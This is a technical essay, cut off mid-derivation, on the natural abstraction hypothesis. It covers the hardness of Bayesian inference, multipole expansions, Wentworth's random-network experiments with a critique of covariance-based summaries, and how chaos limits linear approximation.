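# Efficient representations of natural abstractions: what makes distant information compressible

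## The problem of storing what one region says about another

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why people usually need only a few facts about an object. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He argues that most of the detail in one region of the world makes no difference to regions far away, and that whatever does make a difference fits into a short description. He further supposes that these descriptions are the concepts people use every day, and that other learners, including AI systems, arrive at much the same ones. Before anyone can test this, they have to solve the practical problem of writing down what the state of one region reveals about another.

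### A table for a chair

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (Wentworth, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a wooden chair divided into small patches. Each patch is in one of several states, which might record its position, temperature and strain. The question is how probable the various states of the patches in one leg are, given the states of some patches in another leg.

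The direct approach is a table that gives a probability for every pair of arrangements, one from each leg. If each leg has 50 patches and each patch has ten possible states, then each leg has 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements and the table has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10⁸⁰. In general, the number of entries is the number of states per patch raised to the power of the total number of patches. Here each extra patch multiplies the table's size by ten, so dividing the wood more finely enlarges the table very quickly.

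Yet people reason about chairs, and Wentworth points out that the brain does not have exponentially large storage. He concludes that a more compact representation presumably exists. His argument shows that people store something much smaller than the table, but not that this smaller representation keeps everything relevant.

### Why the table is also hard to compute

A model of the whole chair can be compact. It is usually a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run into each variable from its parents, the few variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a small table of probabilities given its parents, and the probability of a complete arrangement is the product of the matching entries. If every patch has three parents, its table has 10 × 10³ = 10⁴ entries, so a chair of 1,000 patches needs ten million numbers, which easily fit on a laptop.

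The cost comes back with the question about the two legs. Write x for the state of the first leg, y for the second, and z for the 900 patches of seat, back and remaining legs, whose states nobody has observed. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(x, y, z) / Σ_{y′, z} P(x, y′, z),

and the upper sum runs over all 10⁹⁰⁰ arrangements of z, for a single entry of the table. With continuous states the sums turn into what Wentworth calls high-dimensional integrals over "noise" variables.

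No shortcut works for every network, because a Bayesian network can encode a logical puzzle, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, each true or false, and add a fourth variable that is true exactly when "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" holds. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so the fourth variable is true with probability 4/8. Multiplying this probability by eight gives the number of solutions. With hundreds of coins and a long formula, computing the probability would still reveal the number of solutions, which nobody has a fast way to count.

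Such counting problems form the class #P ("sharp P"). Problems in the better-known class NP involve deciding whether a puzzle has any solution, while those in #P involve counting its solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast program with access to a solver for it could compute everything in #P. Cozman and Mauá (2016) take this definition from Leslie Valiant in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*. Wentworth's progress report uses "#P-complete", which would also place the problem inside #P. Since #P problems have whole-number answers and probabilities are generally not whole numbers, "#P-hard", the term he uses in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), is safer.

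Accepting an approximate answer does not avoid this problem in general. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that approximation remains intractable even in surprisingly restricted cases. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, examined the relaxations with guaranteed error bounds that practitioners use and found that most do not reduce the computation needed in the worst case.

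These are all worst-case results, and a chair is not a worst case. Wentworth told a reader in the comments on his progress report that the hard problem was inference with no restriction on the network or the choice of variables. Physical objects do have restrictions, such as their shape. The junction-tree algorithm, a standard exact method, takes time that grows as qᵏ, where q is the number of states per variable and k is roughly the number of variables the method has to handle jointly (*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, 2012). For a rod one patch thick, k is about 1 and the calculation is trivial. For a leg five patches by five in cross-section, k is about 25, so with q = 10 the calculation would take about 10²⁵ steps, which is infeasible.

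The other restriction is noise. Huggins reports Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's result that a randomised algorithm can approximate the answer in reasonable time if none of the probabilities in the network are extreme. The logical puzzle needs a variable that is true or false with certainty given its parents, which is rare among jostling molecules. So the hardness theorem rules out a general exact method, but the cases that matter physically may still be easy. Wentworth reads the theorem the same way and takes it as a reason to start from heuristics and approximations.

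### Four terms

*Mutual information*, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left after learning X. For example, the result of a fair coin flip shares one bit with a photograph of that result and none with the flip of a separate coin.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Two thermometers in a room rise and fall together, but once the room's temperature is known, the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other.

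A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it independent of what lies outside. If we ignore the air, the layer of patches where a chair leg joins the seat is a Markov blanket for the leg. Blankets also give "far away" a meaning. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth describes nested blankets, where any influence from the centre has to pass through every layer. The layers don't define a unit of length, since they can be drawn close together or far apart. But mutual information with the centre never rises from one layer to the next, and it usually falls if noise enters at each layer.

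A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The temperature of the room is latent for someone who has only the two thermometers.

With these terms it is possible to say what a good summary would buy. A summary is a function of a region's detailed state. Suppose f(x) summarises the first leg and g(y) the second, and the two legs are conditionally independent given either summary. Then

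P(y | x) = P(g(y) | f(x)) × P(y | g(y)).

Only the first factor connects the legs; the second concerns the second leg alone. If each summary consists of three numbers with ten levels each, the first factor is a table of 10³ × 10³ entries (one million) instead of 10¹⁰⁰. But even though f has few possible outputs, storing it as a lookup table would take 10⁵⁰ rows. The summaries therefore save space only if f can be computed by a short rule, such as "take the average position of the patches".

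### The hypothesis and its three parts

Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. He treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, one that theorems should eventually settle.

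His evidence for abstractability is mostly familiar successes. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. An electrical engineer replaces a resistor's wire shape and molecular motion with the rule V = IR. Billions of things could affect a sled's speed on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get the same speed each time. In the interview he adds a water bottle, whose position takes about six numbers to describe, with a few more for the lid. These examples are persuasive, but engineers built gears and resistors to behave simply, and scientists write textbooks about the systems they managed to summarise. The examples therefore show that short summaries are common, but not that "most physical systems" have them. His proposed experiment would test that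 broader claim by simulating something realistic in detail and measuring the dimension of the information at a distance.

Human-compatibility is more open to objection. A commenter on the progress report argued that if everyday concepts were already the right summaries, science would take little effort and be finished by now, yet it is notoriously difficult. This seems right against the strong reading, on which people already have all the summaries. It doesn't count against abstractability, because the sled has its dozen relevant variables whether or not anyone has found them. Wentworth himself calls finding such variables, in some sense, the central project of science.

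Convergence depends on the learner as well as on the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the question of convergence more precise. They consider two agents that make identical predictions using different latent variables, and ask when the first agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of the second's.

The cases below mainly concern abstractability, particularly a question it leaves implicit: given that a short summary exists, in what form can it be stored and computed?

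### Shared concepts and redundant information

In *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divide the hypothesis differently, into a *universality hypothesis*, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and a *redundant information hypothesis*, that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well mathematically. They say people sometimes conflate the two, which the word "abstractability" makes easy to do. In a weak sense, the word means only that the universe permits good abstractions, which hardly anyone disputes. Wentworth uses it in a stronger sense that ties good abstractions to information relevant far away.

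Information is redundant here if it can be recovered from many different places. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the gear again. One can learn its rotation speed from any of many small patches of metal, then use the speed to predict the motion of the other patches. The velocity of a single atom can't be inferred from distant patches. One of his formal versions, as Chan and colleagues present it, works by resampling. A variable is picked at random, its value is replaced with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given all the others, and the process is repeated many times. Any information about the original state that survives must have been present in at least two variables. A single atom's jitter is lost the first time that atom is resampled, but the rotation speed survives because each patch is redrawn to be consistent with its neighbours.

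Chan and colleagues attribute to Wentworth an explanation of why most information fails this test. Interactions are local, so a fact has to cross many layers to become available in many places. Each layer adds noise from influences that nobody is tracking, and chaos makes small uncertainties grow quickly. Only facts that each layer passes on almost exactly get through, and conserved quantities such as energy are the standard example.

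Either hypothesis could hold without the other. Two networks might share a concept that reflects no redundancy in the world because they had the same training data, or a redundant quantity might exist that no learner represents. Redundancy also doesn't single out one concept per fact. A gear's temperature and its rotation speed are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, which nobody would call a natural concept. Universality therefore also requires that the abstractions learners use form a roughly discrete set. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence from machine learning as mixed. Researchers can often align the internal representations of different networks, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that on one family of algebraic tasks, networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data still learned different representations.

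### Four tests for a summary

A summary f(X) of a region X, meant for use in a distant region Y, can fail in several unrelated ways. We can tell these failures apart by asking the same four questions about each case that follows.

1. How large is the summary, and does it grow when the region does?
2. How much of the relevant information does it keep? The measure is I(f(X); Y) set against I(X; Y). The first can never exceed the second, and they are equal exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given f(X).
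3. Can anyone compute it? This covers both finding the function f and evaluating it on a given state, and the first is often far harder.
4. Does the same summary serve different distant regions?

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that the summary of the house then depends on the direction. A single description of the house for all purposes has to include both signals, and with enough antennas it is no longer short.

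A summary can easily do well on some of the questions by doing badly on another. A constant is tiny, takes no computation and is the same for every region, but it keeps no information. The complete state of the chair leg keeps everything but is as large as the leg. The layer of patches where the leg joins the seat comes closer. Because it is a Markov blanket, it keeps all the relevant information, and it takes no calculation and serves every region beyond the joint. But a leg twice as thick has four times as many patches in that layer. A better summary would have to stay small as the leg thickens. Wentworth found a summary of this kind when he tried the linear case on a large random network.

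## Linear summaries: a distant mass and a random network

Wentworth's network has an older counterpart in physics. The gravitational pull of a star cluster depends on the position of every star in it, but far away nearly all of the pull comes from the cluster's total mass, with small corrections for its shape. A few lines of algebra give both this summary and a limit on the error it causes. Nobody has such a formula for the network, so its summary has to be computed numerically, and the result is easier to misread.

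### The pull of a distant cluster

Suppose that N masses lie within a distance a of some centre, and that P is a point at a distance r from the centre, with r greater than a. The gravitational potential at P is a single number whose slope gives the pull there. Leaving out the gravitational constant, it is

Φ(P) = Σᵢ mᵢ / dᵢ,

where mᵢ is the i-th mass and dᵢ is its distance from P. Electric charges obey the same formula, except that they can be negative. Used directly, the formula requires the position of every mass.

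Beatson and Greengard, in *A short course on fast multipole methods*, derive a shorter description. Take one mass at a distance ρ from the centre, and let γ be the angle between its direction and the direction of P. By the law of cosines, d² = r² + ρ² − 2rρ cos γ. Since ρ/r is less than 1, 1/d expands in powers of it:

1/d = Σₙ (ρⁿ / rⁿ⁺¹) Pₙ(cos γ), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

The Pₙ are the Legendre polynomials, a fixed list that begins 1, u, (3u² − 1)/2. Their absolute values are at most 1 when u is between −1 and 1.

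This is not yet a summary of the cluster, because γ depends on the mass and on P together. An addition theorem solves the problem by splitting Pₙ(cos γ) into 2n + 1 products. In each product, one factor depends only on the direction of the mass and the other only on the direction of P. The factors are standard functions of direction called spherical harmonics, written Yₙₖ here, with k running from −n to n. After the split, the sum over masses involves nothing about P:

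Mₙₖ = Σᵢ mᵢ ρᵢⁿ Yₙₖ(direction of mass i),

Φ(P) = Σₙ Σₖ Mₙₖ Yₙₖ(direction of P) / rⁿ⁺¹.

The numbers Mₙₖ are the cluster's moments, and the second formula is its multipole expansion. M₀₀ is the total mass. The three moments with n = 1 locate the centre of mass, and they are zero if we measure distances from there. The five with n = 2 describe how elongated or flattened the cluster is. If we stop at n = p, we keep 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2p + 1) = (p + 1)² numbers.

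The error from stopping is easy to bound. No Legendre polynomial exceeds 1 and no ρ exceeds a, so the omitted terms for a unit mass add up to at most the geometric series Σ aⁿ/rⁿ⁺¹ over n > p. If A is the total mass, then

error ≤ A/(r − a) × (a/r)ᵖ⁺¹.

At r = 3a with p = 5, the summary has 36 numbers, however many masses the cluster contains. Since (1/3)⁶ = 1/729, the error is at most A/(1,458a), which is about 0.2% of the leading term A/(3a). Including one more value of n divides the bound by three. With p = 10, the summary has 121 numbers and the error is below 0.001% of the leading term.

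We can check the bound with a dumbbell that has a unit mass at each end, a distance a from the middle. If P lies on the line of the rod, 3a from the middle, the exact potential is 1/(2a) + 1/(4a) = 0.75/a. The total mass alone gives 0.667/a. The terms with odd n cancel, the n = 2 term raises the estimate to 0.741/a, and the n = 4 term raises it to 0.749/a. The remaining error is about 0.0010/a, which is within the bound of 0.0014/a.

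This summary does well on all four tests from the previous section. Its size depends on the accuracy required and not on N. Computing it takes one pass through the masses, and the same moments serve every point outside the cluster. It leaves out some facts about the cluster that have no effect outside. A uniform ball and a point of the same mass have identical fields beyond the ball's surface, so even the complete list of moments doesn't determine how the mass is arranged. Other facts affect the distant field, but very weakly. At r = 3a the moments with n = 20 contribute with a factor of (1/3)²⁰, less than one part in a billion, so an observer would need perfect instruments to recover them. The number of moments worth keeping therefore depends on how precisely the distant field is measured.

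### How the fast multipole method uses the moments

In a simulation of N bodies, every body pulls on every other, so calculating the forces directly takes about N² steps. Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin's fast multipole method cuts this to a number proportional to N for a given accuracy.

Martinsson (2012), in *Encyclopedia entry on "Fast Multipole Methods"*, uses a table of interactions to explain why the expansion takes less computation. Suppose one box contains N masses and a distant box contains M points where we want the potential. The interactions form an M × N table, and using it to compute the potentials takes MN multiplications. The expansion replaces this table with two thin ones. The first turns the N masses into a few moments, and the second turns those moments into the M potentials. With 1,000 masses, 1,000 points and 36 moments, this takes 72,000 multiplications instead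 of a million, without writing out the full table.

In the full problem the sources and targets are the same bodies, and many of them are close together. The method therefore divides space into boxes, each box into smaller boxes, and so on. It then goes through the boxes twice:

- On the way up, it computes moments for the smallest boxes from the bodies inside them. It computes the moments of each larger box from those of the boxes it contains, without going back to the bodies.
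- On the way down, it converts the moments of distant boxes into a short series for their combined potential inside each box, and passes that series on to the smaller boxes within. Only bodies in neighbouring boxes interact one pair at a time.

Beatson and Greengard give timings for three-digit accuracy in three dimensions. With 1,000 bodies, the newest version of the fast method took 8 units of time and direct summation took 14. With 8,000 bodies, the times were 67 and 900. Increasing the number of bodies eightfold made direct summation about 64 times slower and the fast method about eight times slower.

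The shape of the boxes affects how many moments the method needs. A cube of side 1 fits inside a sphere of radius √3/2, and the nearest point in a cube that doesn't touch it is 3/2 from its centre, so the ratio a/r can be as high as 0.58. Converting moments into the second series loses more accuracy, because the error then also depends on the size of the receiving box. For the whole method, *On the Approximation of Local Expansions of Laplace Potentials* (Wala and Klöckner, 2020) reports worst-case error bounds that shrink as (1/2)ᵖ⁺¹ in two dimensions and (3/4)ᵖ⁺¹ in three. Anderson, Nelson and Ning derived a less conservative bound and used it to choose the number of terms separately for each interaction, so that distant pairs of boxes use fewer terms than close ones.

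### Waves do not compress as well

The expansion is short because the potential of a distant mass changes smoothly as the mass moves. Many other influences share this property, including some with no convenient formula, such as the steady flow of heat through a block whose conductivity varies irregularly. The temperature at x due to a point source of heat at y is a function G(x, y), called a Green's function. When x and y lie in separate regions, a sum of products f(x)g(y) can approximate G to within an error ε. For a broad class of such problems, earlier work showed that the number of products needed grows no faster than |log ε|ᵈ⁺¹ in d dimensions. *A unified framework for multiscale spectral generalized FEMs and low-rank approximations* (2023) lowers the exponent to d. In three dimensions, reducing the error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ then multiplies the bound by 8 instead of 16.

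For sound or light of a single frequency, the influence of a source at distance d is cos(kd)/d instead of 1/d, where the wavenumber k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Moving the source half a wavelength towards the observer reverses the sign of its contribution, so details on the scale of a wavelength matter at any distance.

Engquist and Zhao, in *Approximate Separability of the Green's Functions of the Helmholtz Equation*, turned this into a lower limit on the size of a summary. They found that the overlap between the fields of two point sources, measured across a region, falls as a power of kd, where d is the distance between the sources. Sources many wavelengths apart produce nearly unrelated fields, so no small set of functions can approximate all of them. If the sources lie on one surface and the listeners on another, a common case in practice, the number of terms grows roughly as k²,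 so doubling the frequency requires about four times as many.

The loss is gradual. Martinsson says the basic scheme still works with simple changes when the whole domain is at most a few dozen wavelengths across. Beyond that, the larger boxes need too many terms. Fast methods exist for short waves too, but Beatson and Greengard note that compression is fundamental to the version for gravity and not to the version for waves.

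A short summary is also enough if the listeners all lie within a narrow range of directions. *Fast Directional Computation for the High Frequency Helmholtz Kernel in Two Dimensions* (2008) considers sources in a disc with a radius of R wavelengths, and listeners at least R² wavelengths away inside a cone with an angle of about 1/R. The number of terms in the summary then depends on the accuracy but not on R. However, the number of cones needed to cover every direction is proportional to R, so a summary for all directions is long, as it was for Filan's house with its antennas.

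### Finding a summary without a formula

The masses came with an algebraic formula for their influence. Without one, we can look for the summary numerically using the singular value decomposition, which writes any table of numbers M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ is a list of weights for the rows and each vᵢ a list of weights for the columns. The squares of the weights in each list sum to 1, and the u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's. The singular values sᵢ are nonnegative and in decreasing order, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of the table. The sum of the first k pieces has the smallest total squared error of any approximation with k pieces. *Separability of the kernel function in an integral formulation* (2019) uses this fact to connect approximating a table by one of low rank with its continuous form, splitting a function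 G(x, y) into a few products. If we applied the decomposition to a table of 1/d for two distant boxes, we would find the short summary without knowing anything about spherical harmonics.

Wentworth applied it to a table of covariances. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the cross-covariance matrix of regions X and Y, written Σ_XY, lists the covariance of every variable in X with every variable in Y. For most distributions this table misses a great deal. For Gaussian (bell-curve) variables it is enough. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and we learn that X = x, then Y is still Gaussian, with mean

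Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ x

and a spread that is the same for every x. Here Σ_XX is the table of covariances within X, and Σ_YX is Σ_XY with its rows and columns swapped. So x affects our beliefs about Y only by moving the mean, and the mean can move in only as many independent directions as the rank of Σ_YX. That rank is therefore the number of variables in the smallest exact linear summary.

### Wentworth's random network

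The experiment in *Computing Natural Abstractions* used 50,000 Gaussian variables, each a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. Wentworth connected the variables using a Delaunay triangulation, which joins points scattered over a plane to their neighbours to form triangles. Most pairs of variables are then many steps apart, as in physical space. He drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/3. He pictured the network as a solid object whose parts push and pull elastically on their neighbours while heat jostles them.

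He then picked three neighbourhoods at random and computed the cross-covariance matrix of the first with each of the others. The first two contained 109 and 129 variables, so their matrix could have had rank up to 109. Its largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002, with two more around 10⁻⁵ and the rest near 10⁻¹⁰.

The smallest of these are certainly rounding errors. Computers store such numbers to about 16 digits, but Wentworth usually trusts a singular value decomposition to only about eight, so he discounts anything below roughly 10⁻⁸ of the largest value. He concludes that at most seven singular values are nonzero, and probably about three. The values for the first and third neighbourhoods are much larger. They begin with 7.5 × 10¹¹, 5.9 × 10¹⁰ and 2.5 × 10⁸, then drop to about 2,200. By the same standard, he counts at most eight nonzero values, and again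 probably about three.

The next step was to check whether the two distant regions depended on the same things in the first neighbourhood. Each decomposition gives lists of weights for that neighbourhood's variables, and the first two lists from one matched those from the other with correlations of about 0.996. Other runs gave summaries of two, four or five variables, with more or fewer of them matching. The main failures came when the program happened to pick neighbourhoods that overlapped or lay very close together.

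Wentworth tested whether the method had only rediscovered the Markov blanket, the layer of variables at the neighbourhood's edge, by fixing a centre and growing the neighbourhood outwards. In a typical run, the number of variables on the boundary rose while the size of the summary stayed flat, which did not happen with the joint of the chair leg.

The blanket still limits the rank of Σ_XY. If a layer Z separates X from Y in a Gaussian network, then Σ_XY = Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZY, so the rank cannot exceed the number of variables in Z. With random weights, there is no particular reason to expect a rank smaller than the width of the narrowest such layer. The "zeros" in the experiment are therefore probably very small numbers, like the higher moments of a star cluster, which also never quite vanish. The singular values fall very quickly, but we still have to ask what a small one means.

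### Changing the graph and the weights

Wentworth also tried Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of variables has the same chance of being connected. The longest distance in such a graph grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so no two regions are very far apart. He expected poor results, but the summaries came to only 10 or 12 variables, though they matched inconsistently between regions. This suggests that a summary needs less distance to be small than to be shared between regions, although he reports the result only briefly.

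A single chain shows why his choice of weights needs more explanation. Let the first variable have variance 1, and let each later variable equal w times the previous one plus noise of variance 1.

- With w = 0.5 the signal halves at every step while new noise keeps arriving. After 20 steps, the last variable carries less than a trillionth of a nat about the first. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)
- With w = 2 the signal grows so fast that later noise hardly matters, and about 0.69 nats survive over any distance.
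- With w = 1 the information fades slowly. About 0.024 nats remain after 20 steps.

A network has a similar transition as its weights increase. With small weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance and an empty summary is enough, while with large weights a single pattern grows until it dominates the whole system, so one number is enough. Wentworth calls both outcomes boring. He set the weights at the border between them, where he expected the most interesting behaviour, and he argues that a system with short summaries there should also have them at all other weights.

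That seems plausible, since there is less to summarise on either side of the border, but it extends a result at one setting to settings he doesn't report. The choice of regions also matters. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides that reproduces the same singular values, Wentworth makes the more cautious empirical claim that we can pick chunks of the world whose summaries have few dimensions.

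### Covariance is not information

The rank of a cross-covariance matrix does not depend on units. If we record one variable in millimetres instead of metres, a row of the matrix grows a thousandfold but the rank stays the same. The singular values do change, however, so the choice of units can affect which ones we treat as zero.

A measure of information must not depend on the units of the variables. For Gaussian variables, the right quantities are the canonical correlations, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. The first, ρ₁, is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of X's variables and a weighted sum of Y's variables. The second, ρ₂, is the highest possible correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Equivalently, the ρᵢ are the singular values of Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), the cross-covariance matrix after we rescale each region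 so that every direction in it has variance 1.

Different pairs are independent of one another, so their contributions to the mutual information simply add. Within a pair, learning one member reduces the variance of the other to a fraction 1 − ρ² of what it was, and the entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Hence

I(X; Y) = −½ Σᵢ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

Variances do not appear in this formula at all. The following two pairs of variables show how far covariance and information can diverge.

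| | Variance of each variable | Correlation | Covariance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | about 0.005 nats |
| Pair B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 1.96 nats |

If both pairs linked the same two regions, the singular values would be 100,000 and 0.99. Pair A would look 100,000 times more important, although pair B carries about 390 times as much information. If A's variance were a few orders of magnitude larger, a cut-off at 10⁻⁸ of the largest singular value would discard B.

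This could happen in Wentworth's network. A triangulation has about three connections per point, so each variable has about three parents on average. With weights of variance 2/3, the expected variance roughly doubles with each generation, and forty doublings multiply it by about 10¹². This growth probably explains singular values as large as 7.5 × 10¹¹, so the largest singular value may reflect how much the network has amplified a signal more than how much information one region carries about the other.

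Amplification also explains why the singular values fall so steeply. Suppose two equally strong signals cross 40 layers, and each layer multiplies the second's strength relative to the first by 0.7. The second arrives more than a million times weaker than the first, but if the layers add no noise, it can still be recovered perfectly. A steep fall in the singular values is therefore evidence of lost information only when there is noise to obscure the weak signals.

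### When the cut-off is safe

Noise can rescue the cut-off. Suppose that within each region, every weighted sum of length 1 has variance at least σ². To turn a covariance into a correlation we divide by the standard deviations on both sides, and neither is smaller than σ. It follows that

ρᵢ ≤ sᵢ / σ²

for every i. A singular value far below the noise floor σ² therefore guarantees a weak correlation and very little information. The comparison has to be with the noise, though, and the size of the largest singular value is irrelevant to it.

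Every variable in Wentworth's network has its own independent noise, so the network has a noise floor. Suppose for illustration that σ² = 1. With eight reliable digits, the singular values after the third are at most about 0.006 for the first and second neighbourhoods. Each of the remaining 106 directions then carries less than 0.00002 nats, and together they carry less than 0.002, so three variables would be enough.

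The same argument fails for the first and third neighbourhoods. The largest singular value is 7.5 × 10¹¹, so the calculation is reliable only down to about 7,500, thousands of times above the floor. The fourth value, about 2,200, might reflect rounding error, or it might belong to a pair of variables with variances near 2,200 and an almost perfect correlation. The count of three may well be right here too, but it includes only the directions that the computer could resolve. Settling this would require calculating the canonical correlations with more digits.

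The agreement of 0.996 has a related weakness, because a variable with a large variance can make different summaries look alike. For example, a region could have two independent variables, x₁ with variance 10⁶ and x₂ with variance 1. If one distant variable equals 0.001x₁ + x₂ and another, somewhere else, equals 0.001x₁ − x₂, the two are uncorrelated, so a good summary for one doesn't help predict the other. But their covariances with (x₁, x₂) are (1000, 1) and (1000, −1). Scaled to length 1, these two lists of weights have an overlap of 0.999998, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

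The example also shows that a singular vector does not always give the right weights for a summary, although Wentworth describes it as the recipe for one. The weights (1000, 1) amount to using x₁ alone, which accounts for only half the variance of the first distant variable. The formula for the mean of Y contains a factor Σ_XX⁻¹ that corrects for this. Applied to (1000, 1), it gives the weights (0.001, 1), which reproduce the distant variable exactly. A better test of whether two regions need the same summary would apply this correction first and then correlate the resulting summaries. The figure of 0.996 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Wentworth's regions share a summary, though they may still share one.

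Canonical correlations have their own drawback when the covariances are estimated from data, because too few samples can produce perfect correlations between unrelated variables. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 109 and 129 variables, and there are 200 samples of both. Once the averages are subtracted, each variable is a point in a space of 199 dimensions. The weighted sums from one neighbourhood fill 109 of these dimensions and those from the other fill 129. The two sets must share at least 109 + 129 − 199 = 39 dimensions, so the method would report 39 perfect correlations even if the data were pure noise. This problem does not arise with a known network, because the weights determine the covariances.

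### Looking only inside the region

A commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether the second region was necessary. Principal component analysis uses only one region. It finds the weighted sum of the region's variables with the greatest variance, then the next greatest among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The commenter guessed that these sums would closely match Wentworth's summaries, and that the first would be something like the average over the neighbourhood and the second the difference between its top and its bottom.

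The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose x₁ is a local vibration with variance 10⁶ that affects nothing outside, while x₂ has variance 1 and influences variables far away. Principal component analysis ranks x₁ first. The cross-covariance matrix has a row of zeros for x₁, so the method based on it discards x₁ and keeps x₂.

Wentworth replied that they should roughly agree if the region is large enough to contain several chunks that are far apart. Noise stops most information from travelling far even inside the region, so whatever varies together across all the chunks is also what is likely to travel beyond it. For smaller regions, he suggested applying principal component analysis to X and many distant neighbourhoods together. The summary of X should then show up as a component, because variables in all those places vary along with it.

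The commenter accepted this for large regions but pointed out that in a small region, the components would mix what matters outside with the region's internal dynamics. He added that engineers often keep noise low and remove redundancy, so principal component analysis might do worse on designed systems than on natural ones, while the cross-covariance method might do equally well on both. For example, in a machine whose control signal is a faint voltage next to a vibrating motor, the motor accounts for most of the variance even though the voltage determines what happens at the other end of the cable.

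Wentworth expects the cross-covariance method to work directly on physical systems where the noise is small and stays small, which in practice mostly means systems with friction in most of their moving parts. Friction damps small disturbances before they spread. Gas molecules collide without such damping, and each collision magnifies small differences, so a linear approximation soon breaks down.

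## A box of gas: why local linear approximation fails and what survives

Most smooth systems look linear if we zoom in far enough. Wentworth had a method that worked on linear systems, and he hoped to extend it to more complicated systems by treating each small region as linear. In his progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says that chaos became a problem much sooner than he expected. He then turned to statistical mechanics, where physicists already summarise chaotic systems such as gases by the few quantities that never change.

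### Two maps with the same slope

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting points grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth, and mathematicians can estimate it from linear approximations along the system's path. Wentworth expected to calculate something similar locally and use it to work out which information chaos destroys.

Two simple rules show why the rate of growth is not enough. The first doubles any real number x. The second doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x modulo 1), so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. Both rules have slope 2 everywhere, except at ½, where the second jumps. In any small region away from the jump they have the same linear approximation, and both have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2.

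Under the first rule, we can recover the starting point after n steps by dividing by 2ⁿ. Adding noise at every step makes little difference, because the rule then becomes the chain with w = 2 from the previous section, where about 0.69 nats survived over any distance.

The second rule is easiest to follow in binary. Doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. After ten steps, the first ten digits of the starting number are gone. If the digits were independent coin flips, the new state carries no information about those ten. It still contains the digits from the eleventh onwards, which were too small to matter at the start. With a little noise at every step, no information about the starting point survives in the long run.

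The rules differ in their folding. The second rule sends both 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.2, which we can only discover by comparing points half a unit apart. Wentworth makes the same point with a picture of a path that leaves a small box, makes a wide loop and returns close to where it began. A linear approximation inside the box shows how quickly neighbouring paths separate, but not the loop outside the box that brings them back.

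We could keep all the linear pieces and record where each one lands. For one step of the second rule, two pieces are enough, and the record shows that they land on top of each other. But n steps need 2ⁿ pieces, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty steps, so this description grows exponentially, as the table for the chair did.

A commenter on the progress report objected that chaos requires feedback, which a Bayesian network excludes because its arrows never form a loop. But a network can represent feedback if it has a separate copy of each variable for every moment, with arrows running only from one moment to the next. Wentworth replied along these lines, describing a chaotic system as a network that happens to repeat the same rule at every step.

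### Billiard balls

Wentworth's simplified gas is a table of frictionless billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. *A Primer on Chaos*, a later post of his, works out how an error in aim grows. Suppose that balls of radius R stand in a line, a distance L apart, and that we shoot the first at the second with a small angular error Δθ. The first ball arrives off centre by about LΔθ. At contact the two centres are 2R apart, and the struck ball leaves along the line joining them, so its direction is wrong by about

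(L / 2R) × Δθ.

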